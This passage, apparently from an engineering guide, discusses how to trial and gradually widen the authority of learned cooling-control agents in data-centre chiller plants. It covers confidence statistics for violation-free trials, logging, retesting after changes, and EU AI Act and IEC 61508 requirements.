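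Google kept the range deliberately narrow, yet savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to the additional data and describe widening the range as a future step, so an owner need not widen the envelope early just because the first savings are small. But the savings are measured against the plants' own history, so changes in equipment or load could account for part of the gain.

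In the study by Zhan and colleagues, a data centre operator first let the agent run four of the eleven air-cooling units in a room, then six, then all eleven. In separate tests with between one unit and all of them, efficiency tended to improve as the agent controlled more units. The longest comparison ran the agent for two weeks and then the old controllers for two weeks. This is a weaker test than alternating them daily, because the weather can change between the two periods.

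Partial control can also distort the measured savings. If an agent runs four units and has them cool less, the other seven may remove more heat to compensate, and metering only the four would show a false saving. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) gives a similar warning in its title. Zhan and colleagues avoided this error by dividing the energy use of all the room's cooling units by the servers' energy use.

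### Exploring a narrow range and then widening it

A narrow range still leaves room to learn. Lazic and colleagues started with a model that knew nothing about a Google server floor and explored for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each fan speed and valve opening changed at random:

new setting = old setting + random change between −d and d

The software moved any setting outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The range came from records of past operation, and the step limit d protected the hardware. For sites without records, the suggested approach is to start with a cautious range and widen it gradually.

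They compared the resulting controller with one trained on a week of old logs, running each for about a day. With temperature and pressure close to target, fan power and water cost about 7% less under the controller trained on exploration data, although the other had 56 times as much data. As in Luo and colleagues' records, the controller that produced those logs had rarely varied its settings.

Three hours at 30-second intervals is 360 steps. An agent in the example plant that changed the supply setpoint every five minutes would need 30 hours to take that many steps. The agent could explore between 9 and 11 °C with the usual step limits, while the rule-based controller kept deciding which machines run.

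After that, the owner could first extend the setpoint range to 6–11.5 °C, then let the agent control the tower temperature and the pumps, and finally let it stop chillers. Each new permission needs its own trial, because three trouble-free months at 9–11 °C give almost no evidence about how the agent will behave when it can stop chillers.

Before raising the ceiling to 11.5 °C, the engineer should switch off a chiller at full load as a test. The test can begin with water at 9 °C, because the water warms at nearly the same rate from any starting temperature. The water should reach about 11.5 °C when the standby starts after five minutes. If the standby fails, a technician can restart the first chiller, provided its timer allows. By the time that chiller is running, ten minutes into the test, the water will be at 14 °C, still within the limit.

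### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the agent controls the plant for 90 days without a violation. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of such a clean trial is

e^(−rate × 90 days)

If violations occurred at random about once every 30 days, a 90-day trial would have a 5% chance of recording none. A trial with no violations therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only violations more frequent than that.

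| Days under the agent without a violation | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 45 (three months of alternate days) | one every 15 days |
| 90 | one every 30 days |
| 365 | one every four months |
| 1,095 | one a year |

The true rate could be much lower, but the trial doesn't show that it is. Using alternate days improves the energy comparison but halves the evidence about safety.

Assuming a constant rate is optimistic, because the most serious violations would probably follow rare events. If two chillers are running and each trips once a year on average, about 61% of 90-day trials would include no trip and so would not test the 11.5 °C limit. Trips at full load would be rarer still.

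Deliberate trips fill this gap, but counting successes is slow. Five successful recoveries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and an engineer would need 29 in a row to show that fewer than one in ten fail. Each trip also wears the chillers. Measuring the start time and the warming gives more information per test. If the standby takes 4.8, 4.9 and 4.8 minutes to start, the five-minute assumption looks reasonable but tight. Recording only that it passed three times would leave the margin unknown.

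Showing a saving also takes longer than many pilots last. Ali and colleagues used the measured error of their model of a hotel's energy use to estimate how long it takes to measure a saving to within half its size. At 68% confidence, they estimate about four weeks for a 10% saving and about four months for a 5% saving. At 95% confidence, their formula gives roughly 15 weeks and 14 months.

### What to log

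For every violation, the log should record the limit, the size and duration of the breach, the load, the equipment's health and the controller in charge, because averages can obscure violations. In the campus study by Musgrave and colleagues, the chillers' average load rose from 81% to 83% of capacity under the agent, an apparent improvement, even though the agent breached the minimum load more often.

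The log should record what triggered each handback, the condition of the plant and what happened afterwards. A safety analysis should include data from the two hours after each handover, which Luo and colleagues excluded from their energy comparison. If the agent hands over control while the water is warm and the temperature exceeds its limit ten minutes later, the breach belongs in the agent's record.

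When a step has no permitted command, the software should record which rules removed the last candidates. It should also record every command that the local control system refused or changed. A rising number of refusals may be the first sign that the agent's model no longer matches the plant, even while temperatures look normal.

Each record needs the version numbers of the agent, the envelope and the local software. During the trials by Luo and colleagues, their partners made several changes to the program that carried out the agent's commands. Without version numbers, an engineer can't tell which clean days still count as evidence for the current system.

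### Changes that require new tests

The amount of retesting should depend on which assumption a change affects.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Chiller repair or condenser cleaning | full-output test before raising the credited capacity |
| Recalibrated thermometer | comparison with the other sensors, and a capped setpoint until forecasts match the readings |
| New chiller software or start sequence | timed start and one deliberate trip |
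| Changed limit or margin | all simulated faults, and a year of logs to find steps with no permitted command |
| New servers or pipework | new load and warming calculations, then another trial in the narrow range |
| Daily retraining with the same design | automatic checks on stored data before the new model takes over |
| New inputs, reward or type of model | all simulated faults, four weeks of advice, then narrow control |

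With daily retraining, 90 clean days may involve 90 slightly different agents. The record is therefore evidence about the retraining procedure and the envelope together, but only weak evidence about tomorrow's model alone. Test results for limits that retraining cannot change stay valid after each update, which is another good reason to store those limits outside the agent.

Ali and colleagues test each night's new model on days it wasn't trained on before they let it replace the old one, and they keep the old file so that they can restore it. Their software won't start if the saved model doesn't fit the program. Without this check, a model with random settings could produce meaningless commands while every status light stayed green.

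Gradual changes are easier to miss because nobody files a work order for them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that researchers have seen learned controllers get worse in the field as conditions shifted. Repeating the deliberate trip and the simulated faults every year would catch some of this drift.

### What the law and safety standards ask for

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest testing rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. An amendment this year postponed both dates but didn't tie them to the publication of technical standards, so owners can't count on another delay if the standards are late.

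A cooling agent may not be high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the category covers AI that serves as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as narrow, with several conditions that a system must meet together. The Commission's example is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because it has a direct safety function. An agent that only saves energy, behind separate interlocks, doesn't seem to have one. A learned safety filter, or an agent that decides when to shut down equipment, would be much closer to the example. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also refers to the safety of property, which could include servers, so an owner should get legal advice before assuming that the rules don't apply.

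The Act requires high-risk systems to be tested before they enter service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*), and the tests may include real-world conditions. "No problems so far" would not meet this standard. A criterion such as "fewer than one breach a year, at 95% confidence" has the right form, but demonstrating it by operation alone would take three years without a breach.

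The Act presumes that systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards meet its requirements, but most of those standards don't exist yet. The October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still working on the rest.

Change control has legal consequences too. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Daily retraining with the same model and limits probably wouldn't count, while giving the agent a new safety role probably would. The version log would help an owner show which kind of change was made.

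Functional-safety standards require much stronger evidence. For functions that work continuously, even the lowest level of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing that at 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between using AI to perform a safety function and using other measures to keep AI from interfering with one. The second approach is far more practical for the example plant. The owner then has to prove that the interlocks work and that the agent can't change or disable them, which technicians can test in days.
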